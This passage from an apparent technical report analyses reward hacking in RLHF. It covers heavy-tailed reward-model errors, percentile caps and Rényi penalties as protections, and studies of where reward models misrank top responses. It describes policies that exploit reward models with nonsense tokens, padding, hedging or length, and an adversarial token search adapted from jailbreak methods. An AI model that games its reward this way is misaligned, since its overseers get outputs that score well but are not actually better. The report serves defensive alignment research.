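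In practice the error and the quality are probably not independent, and weaker conditions that sound adequate are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is standard normal. The error has variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher proxy scores no longer raises quality without limit, because almost all the top scores are mediocre responses with lucky errors. (They give the limit of average quality as 0. It should be 1, since among the noisy responses those with quality near 1 need the least luck.)

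If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error cannot explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues then attribute the fall to dependence between error and quality, because a policy that selects for large errors may also pick up bad features. They leave open that stronger searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's models might have had heavy tails even if the open ones did not.

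### How heavy the tails of real reward models are

Strictly speaking, a reward model's scores cannot be heavy-tailed, because a language model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum. In practice, it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts were roughly normal, as were Pythia's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail but another test was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues concluded that Starling's scores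 are probably light-tailed under a real reference policy, since Llama is closer to such a policy than random tokens are.

Sampling will usually miss very rare exploits. If one response in a million is badly overrated, 16,000 samples have a 98% chance of missing it. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method normally used to break models' safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and Llama's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. The search covered a minute part of the possible sequences, so there might still be an exploit that raises the score as much with less divergence.

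More recent evidence is less reassuring. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a policy to attack a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, without the prompt, so the policy could earn high scores with nonsense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became clearly heavier than a normal distribution's. The theorem concerns the reference policy's scores, whereas these come from a policy that had already learned to exploit the reward model. Still, they show that a light tail before training doesn't guarantee a light tail later.

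### What a cap adds

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they don't calculate how much protection a particular bound gives. The two limits below come from a short derivation done for this report, starting from the formula for the optimum, and are not published theorems.

Suppose all clipped scores for a prompt lie between $a$ and $b$. A response's weight is at most $e^{b/\beta}$ and $Z$ is at least $e^{a/\beta}$, so the optimal policy raises a response's probability by at most a factor of $e^{(b-a)/\beta}$. With bounds of −1.5 and 1.5, this factor is about 403 at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.05$ it is about $10^{26}$, which is too large to give any practical protection.

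A related bound on the KL divergence has the same weakness. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) derives it by comparing the optimum with the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. The optimum must do at least as well on the objective, so its KL divergence is at most its gain in average score divided by $\beta$. For scores between −1.5 and 1.5 and $\beta = 0.05$, that allows up to 60 nats, which is about the KL divergence of the exploited policies in Huang and colleagues' runs.

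A percentile cap gives a much stronger limit. Let the cap $U$ be the percentile $p$ of the reference policy's scores on the prompt in question, with $p$ written as a fraction. At least a share $1-p$ of the reference policy's responses then have a clipped score $r'$ of exactly $U$. They alone contribute $(1-p)\,e^{U/\beta}$ to $Z$, and no response has a weight above $e^{U/\beta}$. So

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{r'(y)/\beta}}{Z} \le \frac{e^{U/\beta}}{(1-p)\,e^{U/\beta}} = \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

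Because the coefficient $\beta$ cancels, a cap at the 95th percentile limits the increase to a factor of 20, and a cap at the 99th limits it to a factor of 100, however small $\beta$ is and however high the raw scores go. Neither limit requires a floor on the scores. The 95th-percentile cap also keeps the optimum's KL divergence on that prompt below the logarithm of 20, which is about 3.0 nats.

Suppose the reference policy writes an exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit has a raw score of 15. If the other responses have standard normal scores, the 95th-percentile cap is 1.645. The table shows the exploit's share of the optimal policy's output.

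| $\beta$ | Exploit's share without cap | Exploit's share with cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.00021% |
| 1 | 66% | 0.00035% |
| 0.5 | 99.9999% | 0.00067% |
| 0.05 | Almost exactly 100% | 0.0018% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the exploit takes nearly all the probability without a cap and less than 0.001% with one. With the cap, its share is at most 0.002% at any $\beta$. A strong enough KL penalty also controls this exploit, as the first row shows, but at $\beta = 2$ the policy learns little: the average score of its ordinary responses rises by only half a standard deviation, compared with two standard deviations at $\beta = 0.5$.

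The cap must apply to each response's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead applies a bounded function to the policy's average score. With a heavy tail, a policy can get close to the function's maximum through a few extreme responses, with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Nearly all the policies that do best on that objective are no more useful than the reference policy.

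All these limits describe the exact optimum, which training may not reach, and a real network can't adjust each response's probability separately. Fu and colleagues' variance theorem is about a different matter, the noise in the returns during training.

### What the cap costs at the top

The cap limits how much the policy can favour excellent responses as well as exploits. As $\beta$ goes to zero, responses below the cap lose all their weight, and the optimum becomes the reference policy restricted to its top 5% of responses by proxy score. Within that 5%, responses keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, so the probability of an excellent answer rises by the same factor as that of one that barely reached the cap.

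For normally distributed scores, the top 5% average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The capped optimum cannot exceed that average for any $\beta$. Best-of-n sampling reaches about the same level with 30 samples. At $\beta = 0.5$, the capped optimum in the example gains 1.33 standard deviations, while an uncapped optimum gains 2.0 if there is no exploit to find. If the reward model's top scores are accurate, capping sacrifices a real improvement equal to that difference.

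Clipping can remove important differences between extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward, profit, has heavy tails. Clipping would leave the agent indifferent between a large gain and a huge one, or between a bad loss and ruin. They warn that clipping could misspecify RLHF rewards in the same way, though it does little harm when the raw score was never the true objective.

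### Where the 20-fold limit fails

The twentyfold limit gives less protection against exploits that are already common. It applies to groups of responses as well as to single ones, so a fault that appears in one in 1,000 reference responses can reach 2% of the optimal policy's output, and one that appears in 3% can reach 60%. A fault that appears in 5% or more could appear in every response without exceeding the limit. Padding and flattery are more likely to be in this range than gibberish, because ordinary models already produce them.

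A cap also does not correct errors below it. If the reward model scores a wrong answer at the 90th percentile and the right answer at the 60th, clipping at the 95th changes neither score, and the optimal policy still favours the wrong answer. Correcting this requires a different score, which lower-bound scoring attempts to provide.

With global bounds, the guarantee fails on some prompts. The limit for each prompt is 1 divided by the share of its reference responses that reach the cap, and a global 95th percentile fixes that share only on average across prompts. If one response in 10,000 reaches the cap on a hard prompt, the limit there is a factor of 10,000. In the earlier coding example, an exploit at the global cap scored 3.5 points more than the best ordinary response. At $\beta = 0.05$, this multiplies its weight relative to any ordinary response by at least $e^{70}$, so an exploit that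 makes up one in a million reference responses ends up with nearly all the probability.

Per-prompt caps depend on the sample used to set them. If developers set each cap at the highest of eight reference scores, then on about 8% of prompts, less than 1% of the reference policy's responses score above the cap. The limit on those prompts is more than 100 times instead of the intended 20 or so.

Finally, the result requires a KL penalty, however small. With $\beta = 0$, every policy that writes only responses at the cap achieves the same maximum, including one that writes only the exploit. A small penalty breaks the tie in favour of spreading probability across the top 5% in the same proportions as the reference policy.

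### Changing the penalty instead of the score

Zhang and colleagues leave the score unbounded and replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. For an order $\alpha$ above 1, this divergence is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ falls to 1 and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Higher orders more heavily penalise a large increase in the probability of a few rare responses, which is how catastrophic Goodhart can occur despite a KL penalty.

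Their theorem assumes that the chance of a score lying more than $t$ from the reference average falls at least as fast as $2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, where $K$ sets the scale. The tail is like a normal distribution's at $\theta = 2$ and heavy below $\theta = 1$. For any policy, the rise in average proxy score is at most a constant times $(D_\alpha + C)^{1/\theta}$, plus another constant, where $C$ depends on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. Limiting the Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ thus limits the proxy score even with some heavy tails. But the assumption excludes tails as heavy as $1/t^3$, and the theorem does not address true quality.

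For best-of-n, the Rényi divergence is at most $\log n$, so the possible gain in proxy score grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Best-of-n is therefore fairly safe from runaway scores. It also makes any response at most $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy, since each of the $n$ draws comes from that policy.

With a limit on Rényi divergence, the best policy weights a response by $(r-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ if its score exceeds a threshold $t$, and gives it no probability otherwise. The weight grows as a power of the score, not exponentially. In the one-in-a-million example, with $\alpha = 2$ and a threshold of 1, the exploit becomes 168 times more likely and reaches 0.017% of the output. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and every response above the threshold gets the same boost. If no response's probability can then rise by more than a factor of 20,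 the policy with the highest average raw score is the reference policy restricted to its top-scoring 5% of responses. A 95th-percentile cap produces this same policy when $\beta$ goes to zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and scoring it with a larger reward model not used in training. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the signs. The larger model's score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The attack on the Skywork reward model showed a similar difference between the KL penalty and Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

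Both penalties used a coefficient of 1. Rényi divergence never falls as $\alpha$ rises, so the higher orders also penalised the same policy more heavily, and some of the improvement may come from stronger regularisation. Zhang and colleagues did not test a cap, but its effect can be predicted from the optimum. Raising scores to a power in this way preserves their order, so the same 5% of responses would be at a per-prompt cap and the 20-fold limit would not change.

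### How errors grow when the policy moves

Limiting probability ratios also limits how much worse the reward model's errors can get during training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model is accurate on its training data but still leads to a bad policy.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how far the error can grow. They assume that learned and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1. The average error on the new policy's responses is then at most

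$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{train}}\big[(D_\pi/D_{\mathrm{train}})^2\big]} \times \text{root-mean-square error on the training distribution},$$

where $D_\pi$ and $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ are the distributions of prompts and responses under the new policy and in the reward model's training data. The first factor is 1 if the two are identical, and infinite or undefined if the policy has moved too far from the data.

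Percentile clipping keeps this factor small if the training data also consist of the reference policy's responses to the same kinds of prompt. If no ratio exceeds 20, the average squared ratio is at most 20, because the ratios average 1. The factor is then at most $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. If the only protection is that scores lie between 0 and 1, the limit on the factor at $\beta = 0.05$ is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With clipping, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in training becomes an average error of at most 0.45. That is still nearly half the reward range, but it is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual error may be smaller. Developers usually can't calculate this guarantee, because they would need the true rewards to measure the training error, and preference labels don't reveal them.

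Tang and colleagues' full bound also covers the noise from evaluating a policy on a finite sample and the effect of clipping the KL penalty. Some implementations reduce this noise by limiting each response's log-ratio to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Under the bound, $\tau$ is best chosen so that the clipped share shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 prompts, one response each and 95% confidence, the share is about 6%. Clipping the log-ratio can weaken the protection that a reward cap gives. An exploit whose probability rises from one in a million to nearly one has a log-ratio of 13.8, but with $\tau = 5$ the penalty counts only 5. The 20-fold limit assumes the exact KL penalty, so it does not hold when the log-ratio is clipped.

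### Clipped rewards and users who disagree

So far, true quality has been a single number, but users may disagree about which response is better. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models each user as having a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A user prefers response $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(s(u_y - u_z))$, where a larger $s$ makes choices more consistent. (The papers write $s$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) RLHF fits one reward model to all users' choices. Its distortion is the highest average utility a policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy RLHF produces, in the worst case over populations of users.

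Even with unlimited comparisons, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $s/2$ if each user compares only one pair. For $s = 5$, the exact figure is 2.5. RLHF can do far worse when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which its distortion grows exponentially with $s$, or without limit if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently.

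*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICLR 2026) analyses RLHF with reward clipping and finds much milder distortion. It traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those of the reference policy. If $B$ is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, the distortion grows in proportion to $sB$, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of KL penalties. If the preference data come from the reference policy itself, the distortion grows only in proportion to $s$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

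The theorem covers clipped RLHF as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from clipping. It does give developers a second reason to collect preference pairs from the reference policy. Doing so also keeps the error factor in Tang and colleagues' bound small when a percentile cap limits how far the policy can move.

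## Measurements of where in the score range reward models are wrong

Whether a cap removes error or useful signal depends on how well the reward model ranks the responses that score above the cap. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing reward-model scores with an independent check, such as running a program against tests. Their results seem to disagree, largely because the studies measured different things.

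### Scores as predictors of working code

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, found that reward-model scores were more reliable at the top and bottom of the range than in the middle. A fine-tuned model wrote ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a Python benchmark with tests for every problem. The researchers grouped programs with similar scores, calculated the share of working programs in each group, and repeated the process ten times. The ten repetitions gave similar shares for scores above 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, but more varied shares for scores in the middle. Two other code benchmarks and two sets of Chinese school mathematics problems showed the same pattern.

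Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfectly calibrated reward model. In a group of 100 programs, the observed share that work has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points if half are expected to work, and 2.2 points if 95% are.

Consistent scores also don't guarantee a correct ranking. If 95% of programs scored 0.8 work, and so do 95% of those scored 0.9, both scores are reliable in this study's sense. But programs with the higher score are no more likely to work, so capping scores at 0.8 would lose no useful information. Some high scores are wrong. One high-scoring program for converting fractions to decimals misplaced the bracket around the repeating digits because it mixed two approaches that each work on their own.

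The researchers also calculated $R^2$ for three policies from one RLHF run. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in correctness that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. Each data point was a group of similarly scored responses.

| Policy | All responses | Top-ranked response per prompt | Top- and bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.886 | 0.454 | 0.952 |
| Midway | 0.907 | 0.389 | 0.956 |
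| At the end | 0.876 | 0.431 | 0.946 |

$R^2$ depends on the spread of the scores as well as the size of the errors. Suppose each prompt has ten responses with normally distributed scores, and errors are equally large everywhere. Keeping only the top and bottom responses multiplies the variance of the scores by 2.7, which by itself would raise $R^2$ from 0.886 to about 0.95, so the last column is weak evidence that extreme scores are more accurate. Keeping only the top response cuts the variance to about a third and would lower $R^2$ to about 0.73. The measured values are far below 0.73, so scores may well predict correctness less accurately among top-ranked responses, although averaging over fewer responses could also have lowered the measured values.

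PF-PPO, the method that came out of this work, samples several responses to each prompt and trains on a selection of them. A model trained with PPO on all the sampled responses solved 29.8% of competition problems from LeetCode. Training on the top-scoring response half the time and a random other one the rest of the time raised this to 33.0%, and training on the top and bottom responses gave 30.4%. Training on the top response alone gave 16.8%. The researchers think the model in that case lacked bad examples to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about the accuracy of top scores.

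PF-PPO also beat ordinary PPO when the reward was an exact check of the final answer, scoring 83.8% against 82.1% on one mathematics benchmark. An exact check produces no noisy scores to filter out, so some of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps from comparing several responses to the same prompt.

### Telling excellent responses from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best responses cause most exploitation. Their theory expresses true quality as a percentile of the reference policy's responses, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy scores have the same even spread, but the reward model may assign them in the wrong order. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response with score $u$, the average quality at the optimum is

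$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}.$$

The exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight. At $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of scores has 63% of the weight and the bottom half has 0.7%, so a reward model that reverses the order of the worst tenth does almost no harm. (These values of $\beta$ apply to scores between 0 and 1, so they are not comparable with the 0.05 in earlier examples.)

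The formula also shows when a cap helps. The table gives the average quality at the optimum for a reward model that ranks everything correctly, for one that reverses the order of the top tenth, and for either one with a cap at the 90th percentile.

| $\beta$ | Correct ranking | Top tenth reversed | Either, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

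With a weak KL penalty, the cap gains 0.05 if the ranking above it is reversed and loses 0.05 if that ranking is perfect. With a stronger penalty, the cap does slightly worse than no cap even when the ranking is reversed, because the policy has not moved far enough for the reversal to matter much.

Reversing the top tenth only reorders good responses, so average quality never falls much below 0.9. Exploitation is more like swapping the best 1% of responses with the worst 1%. Without a cap, average quality then falls to 0.01 or less as $\beta$ approaches zero. With a cap at the 95th percentile, it stays at about 0.78 because the bad responses make up only a fifth of the policy's output.

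The experiments used rubrics instead of a trained reward model. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini checked which ones a response met, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. On 1,000 prompts, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own choice between two responses 66.2% of the time when both came from a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and 40.3% of the time when both came from the stronger Qwen3-8B.

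The test counted ties as errors, and two good responses can easily tie by meeting the same criteria. The 40.3% accuracy therefore reflects both wrong rankings and ties, and can be below 50% even if the model does not rank worse than guessing. A tie between good responses gives the policy nothing to exploit, and a cap is designed to create such ties. Pairs of good responses are probably also harder for any judge to rank, including GPT-4.1.

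The best evidence for the theory comes from comparing two ways of refining the rubrics. In both, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a pair of responses to each prompt and asked it to add criteria that separated them. The pair came from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one case and from a better one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the other.

| Pair used to refine the rubric | Agreement, weaker pairs | Agreement, stronger pairs | Win rate after training, medical prompts |
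|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| Good model | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| Better model | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% |

The win rate is measured against Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as judge. Rubrics refined on the better model's responses were slightly less accurate on weak pairs and more accurate on strong ones, and training with them produced the better policy on all four prompt sets. In longer runs on medical and financial prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubrics over several rounds on varied, excellent responses delayed the decline.

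### Why the two findings are compatible

The difference between the two groups' results is not explained by one sampling ordinary model outputs and the other sampling an optimised policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues took their stronger pairs from Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained against their rubrics. The $R^2$ measurements included policies during and after RLHF, and those results barely differed from the results from before RLHF.

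Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested whether a high score means that a program probably works, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the score identifies the better of two good responses. A reward model can do well on the first test and badly on the second, and the low $R^2$ for top-ranked programs suggests that this was true of the code reward model too.

The two groups also compared different sets of responses. The code study pooled programs from all problems, so a high score might partly indicate an easy problem. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so knowing that the prompt is easy doesn't help rank them. Placing a cap requires knowing how quality changes with rank among those responses.

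### How quality changes with rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured this for best-of-n sampling. They rank responses to the same prompt by score and define $Q(u)$ as the average true quality at percentile $u$. The average quality of the response that best-of-n selects is then

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near the top. At $n = 64$, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. The researchers prove that $V_n$ can decline only if $Q$ turns downwards somewhere. This result depends only on the ranks of the scores, not on their scale.

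Their main statistic, the tail excess, is the average quality of the top-ranked responses minus the average quality of all responses. If rewards are capped at the 87.5th percentile for each prompt, then as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to its top-ranked eighth of responses. The tail excess of that eighth equals the gain in true quality over the reference policy. If it is negative, training to the capped optimum is worse than not training.

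The researchers calculated the tail excess for 13 reward models on five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and code. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. The tail excess was positive for 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task. The six negative results were all on MBPP+, a set of Python problems.

Best-of-n got steadily worse as n increased for three of those six reward models, so picking a response at random was better than using the scores. With InternLM2-7B, the share of correct programs fell by 17 percentage points between one sample and 32. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share peaked at two samples and then fell by 6 points.

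Zhang, Shen and colleagues had found high scores reliable on the closely related MBPP benchmark. But they trained their reward model on programs from the model they later optimised, whereas the public data pair existing reward models with other developers' language models. Gui and colleagues also found that the risk depended on which language model wrote the responses, so a reward model that is accurate at high scores in one project may not be in another.

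No feature of unlabelled scores, including the spread of the highest ones, replaces this kind of measurement. The researchers tested how well several statistics predicted, on held-out data, where limiting $n$ would help. They measured this by area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The tail excess reached 0.98, while the spread of the top scores reached only 0.36. Ordinary ranking accuracy over all pairs reached 0.97, so a standard accuracy test is nearly as good at finding the worst cases, but it cannot show at which percentile the problem starts.

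Best-of-n can also fail when the reward model has high ranking accuracy. In a simulation, the researchers gave the worst responses the largest errors. Best-of-n ended up doing worse than random selection, even though the errors were normally distributed and therefore light-tailed. As in Kwa and colleagues' light-tailed example, the responses with the widest error distributions eventually supply nearly all the extreme scores. In one of the failing cases, the simulated reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

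Changing the input format can also make a reward model's highest scores less reliable. The researchers generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with a reward model from the Tulu 3 project. With the model's normal input, the top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When the model received only the answers, without the questions or the usual chat format, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average. When the questions were hidden but the chat format was kept, the top 1% were still correct 4.9 points more often than average, so the changed format probably did more damage than the missing questions.

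### Different scores for equally good answers

Reward models usually give different scores to responses at the top of the range even when those responses are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win one, scored −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

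On a benchmark of such questions, four reward models scored correct answers clearly above wrong ones in 93% to 99% of pairs, but gave equally good answers nearly equal scores only 35% to 45% of the time. The differences in score between equally good answers often follow features that a policy can learn, such as style, so they don't average out over training as random noise would.

The proposed remedy replaces scores with a few discrete levels. The reward model scores each response four times, each time with a small random part of its network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), and the variation between the four scores is used to estimate uncertainty. An algorithm then groups responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount and uses each group's rank as the reward. This made GRPO training about 15% slower.

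When the scores of the reward model GRM were discretised, the share of equally good answer pairs with nearly equal scores rose from 41% to 79%, but the share of correct answers scored clearly above wrong ones fell from 97% to 83%. The changes were smaller for Skywork V1, from 42% to 53% and from 99% to 97%.

In the controlled training runs, the irrelevant style was hedging, with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". When 20% of preference pairs rewarded hedging, policies trained on raw scores hedged more and more and got worse at the task. Discretising the scores largely prevented this. Clipping may have failed in the same test because the bonus for hedging lay within the ordinary range of scores. A cap would then leave the bonus in place while removing differences between the best responses.

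Discretising improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons (four existing reward models, two KL coefficients and three benchmarks) and never made it significantly worse. Each setting had only three runs, and one discretised run failed completely, which widened the error bars in its comparison.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace extreme scores to how reward models compute them. The last layer multiplies the hidden state, a vector that represents the prompt and response, by a fixed set of weights. Doubling the vector's length without changing its direction doubles the score, from 3 to 6 or from −3 to −6. The researchers found that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of these vectors vary too much, which they consider the main reason reward models generalise poorly to new prompts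 and responses.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the reward model's training loss that pushes the sum of the scores in each batch towards zero. The researchers report that this reduces outliers, although a zero sum does not strictly limit any one score, since 12 and −12 cancel out. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty raised accuracy on difficult preference comparisons by more than 5%. Policies trained with these models wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The shorter responses suggest that the policies were gaining less reward from padding.

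If the size of an extreme score partly reflects vector length instead of quality, capping such scores at the same value should lose little information about quality. This is an inference from the mechanism, since the results do not include a comparison of accuracy across the score range.

### Where to put the cap

These measurements lead to a simple rule for a per-prompt cap when the KL penalty is weak. With the cap at percentile $p$, the optimal policy's average quality approaches $A(p)$, the average of $Q$ above $p$. Differentiating gives

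$$A'(p) = \frac{A(p) - Q(p)}{1-p}.$$

Raising the cap helps as long as responses above it are better, on average, than those at it, and the cap is too high once they are worse. If quality rises with score all the way to the top, this rule implies using no cap, although a measured curve cannot rule out exploits too rare to appear in the sample.

The right percentile therefore depends on the reward model and the task. In Gui and colleagues' tests on mathematics, best-of-n with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model was still improving at 256 samples, so quality was probably still rising at the 99th percentile, and a cap at the 95th would have discarded useful signal. With the Tulu model, performance peaked at 64 samples and the later decline was too small to distinguish from chance, so a cap near the 98th percentile would probably have done little harm. For Eurus-RM-7B on code, performance peaked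 at two samples, which suggests that even a cap at the 95th percentile would have been far too high.

Developers can estimate the curve if they can check true quality. With 500 prompts and 32 responses to each, the top two responses per prompt make a group of 1,000. If 80% of them are correct, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, or somewhat more because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. That is precise enough to detect a clear fall in quality as scores rise, but not to choose between the 95th and 96th percentiles as a clipping threshold. If responses can't be checked automatically, as with advice or essays, people or a stronger model have to label them, and their errors are likely to be largest among the best responses.

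### What reference samples cannot show

Reference samples miss rare exploits, but a cap limits how often the optimal policy can produce them. If developers check 1,000 reference responses and find no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. With a per-prompt cap at the 95th percentile, the optimal policy can produce such an exploit at most 20 times as often as the reference policy, or in 6% of its output. Finding no exploit in 10,000 responses would lower this limit to 0.6%.

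Actual training may exceed that limit, because a network that learns one exploit may produce similar ones for other prompts. The $R^2$ values before and after RLHF, 0.886 and 0.876, are mildly reassuring, but they come from one kind of task and are based on averages over groups of responses, so an exploit in 1% of responses would hardly change them.

The labelled check is therefore worth repeating on checkpoints saved during training, with the cap kept at its original value. If the share of good responses among those at the cap falls between checkpoints, the policy is increasingly reaching the cap with responses that the reward model overrates.

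## Training experiments with clipped and bounded rewards

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with percentile clipping and compared the result with an otherwise identical run without it. Of the closest studies, *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* winsorises advantages, but in an image generator, and *LongR* only sets a lower limit on a reward based on token likelihoods. The evidence on percentile clipping is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments that clipped scores at a fixed value or at a number of standard deviations, or that used a smooth curve instead of a clip.

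### Early trials of reward clipping

Zheng and colleagues ran their clipping trials in 2023 on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model. With plain PPO, the proxy score climbed and the training loss converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better. The collapsed policy produced longer responses with lower perplexity, meaning that it assigned higher probability to each next word. The researchers recommend monitoring response length, perplexity and KL divergence during training, because the proxy score and the loss did not reveal the collapse.

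Dividing the reward model's scores by a running standard deviation, without clipping, barely changed the training curves. Normalising and clipping them made training more stable. Clipping at 0.3 standard deviations seemed only to postpone the collapse. If scores are normally distributed, 76% of them fall outside those bounds, so most responses earn one of only two rewards. Clipping the advantages worked about as well as clipping the scores, but the threshold was harder to tune, and it conflicted with clipping the critic's loss.

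Only a penalty on KL divergence or on entropy kept training stable for long. With the entropy penalty, changing the clipping threshold by 10% made training fail, so the researchers chose the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05 in the main trial. Their final recipe combined this penalty with reward clipping and several other measures, and training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, annotators preferred the trained model 62% of the time and the starting model 5% of the time. Because this result reflects the whole recipe, it can't show how much the clipping contributed.

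*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested clipping more systematically, using response length as the sign of exploitation. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with PPO over a large grid of settings. They left the score unclipped or clipped it at ±4 or ±2 before subtracting the KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies with the starting model on 300 prompts. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the researchers compared the best results each clip achieved at a given average length.

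A well-chosen reward clip improved results at lengths near the starting model's average of 220 tokens, but it also made other settings harder to tune. Without reward clipping, a smaller $\varepsilon$ in PPO's ratio clip added about 2.5 points to the win score. With reward clipping, $\varepsilon$ values of 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2, and the KL coefficient hardly mattered.

The researchers also tried ReMax, which has no critic. Its baseline is the score of the response the policy generates by always picking the most likely token. Clipping at ±1 hindered learning with ReMax because it kept the policy from moving towards higher-scoring responses. If the sampled response and the baseline response both score above 1, clipping makes their rewards equal, and the prompt only trains the policy to stay close to the reference policy.

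Chen and colleagues concluded that clipping needs careful tuning. This is unsurprising for fixed limits, because score ranges differ so much between reward models. Percentile bounds would remove the need to adjust the limits to each model's score range, but developers would still have to choose the percentile.

Their own remedy was to give the reward model two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other trained not to, and to discard the first before reinforcement learning. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, and the correlation between score and length fell to −0.03. At equal lengths, the resulting policies did better than those from a larger search over clipping settings and length penalties.

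### Nine reward signals compared

The main experiment by Fu and colleagues is the closest to a direct test. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Their reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. The KL coefficient was 0.005, a tenth of the value in the main trial by Zheng and colleagues, so the policy had a lot of freedom to maximise the score.

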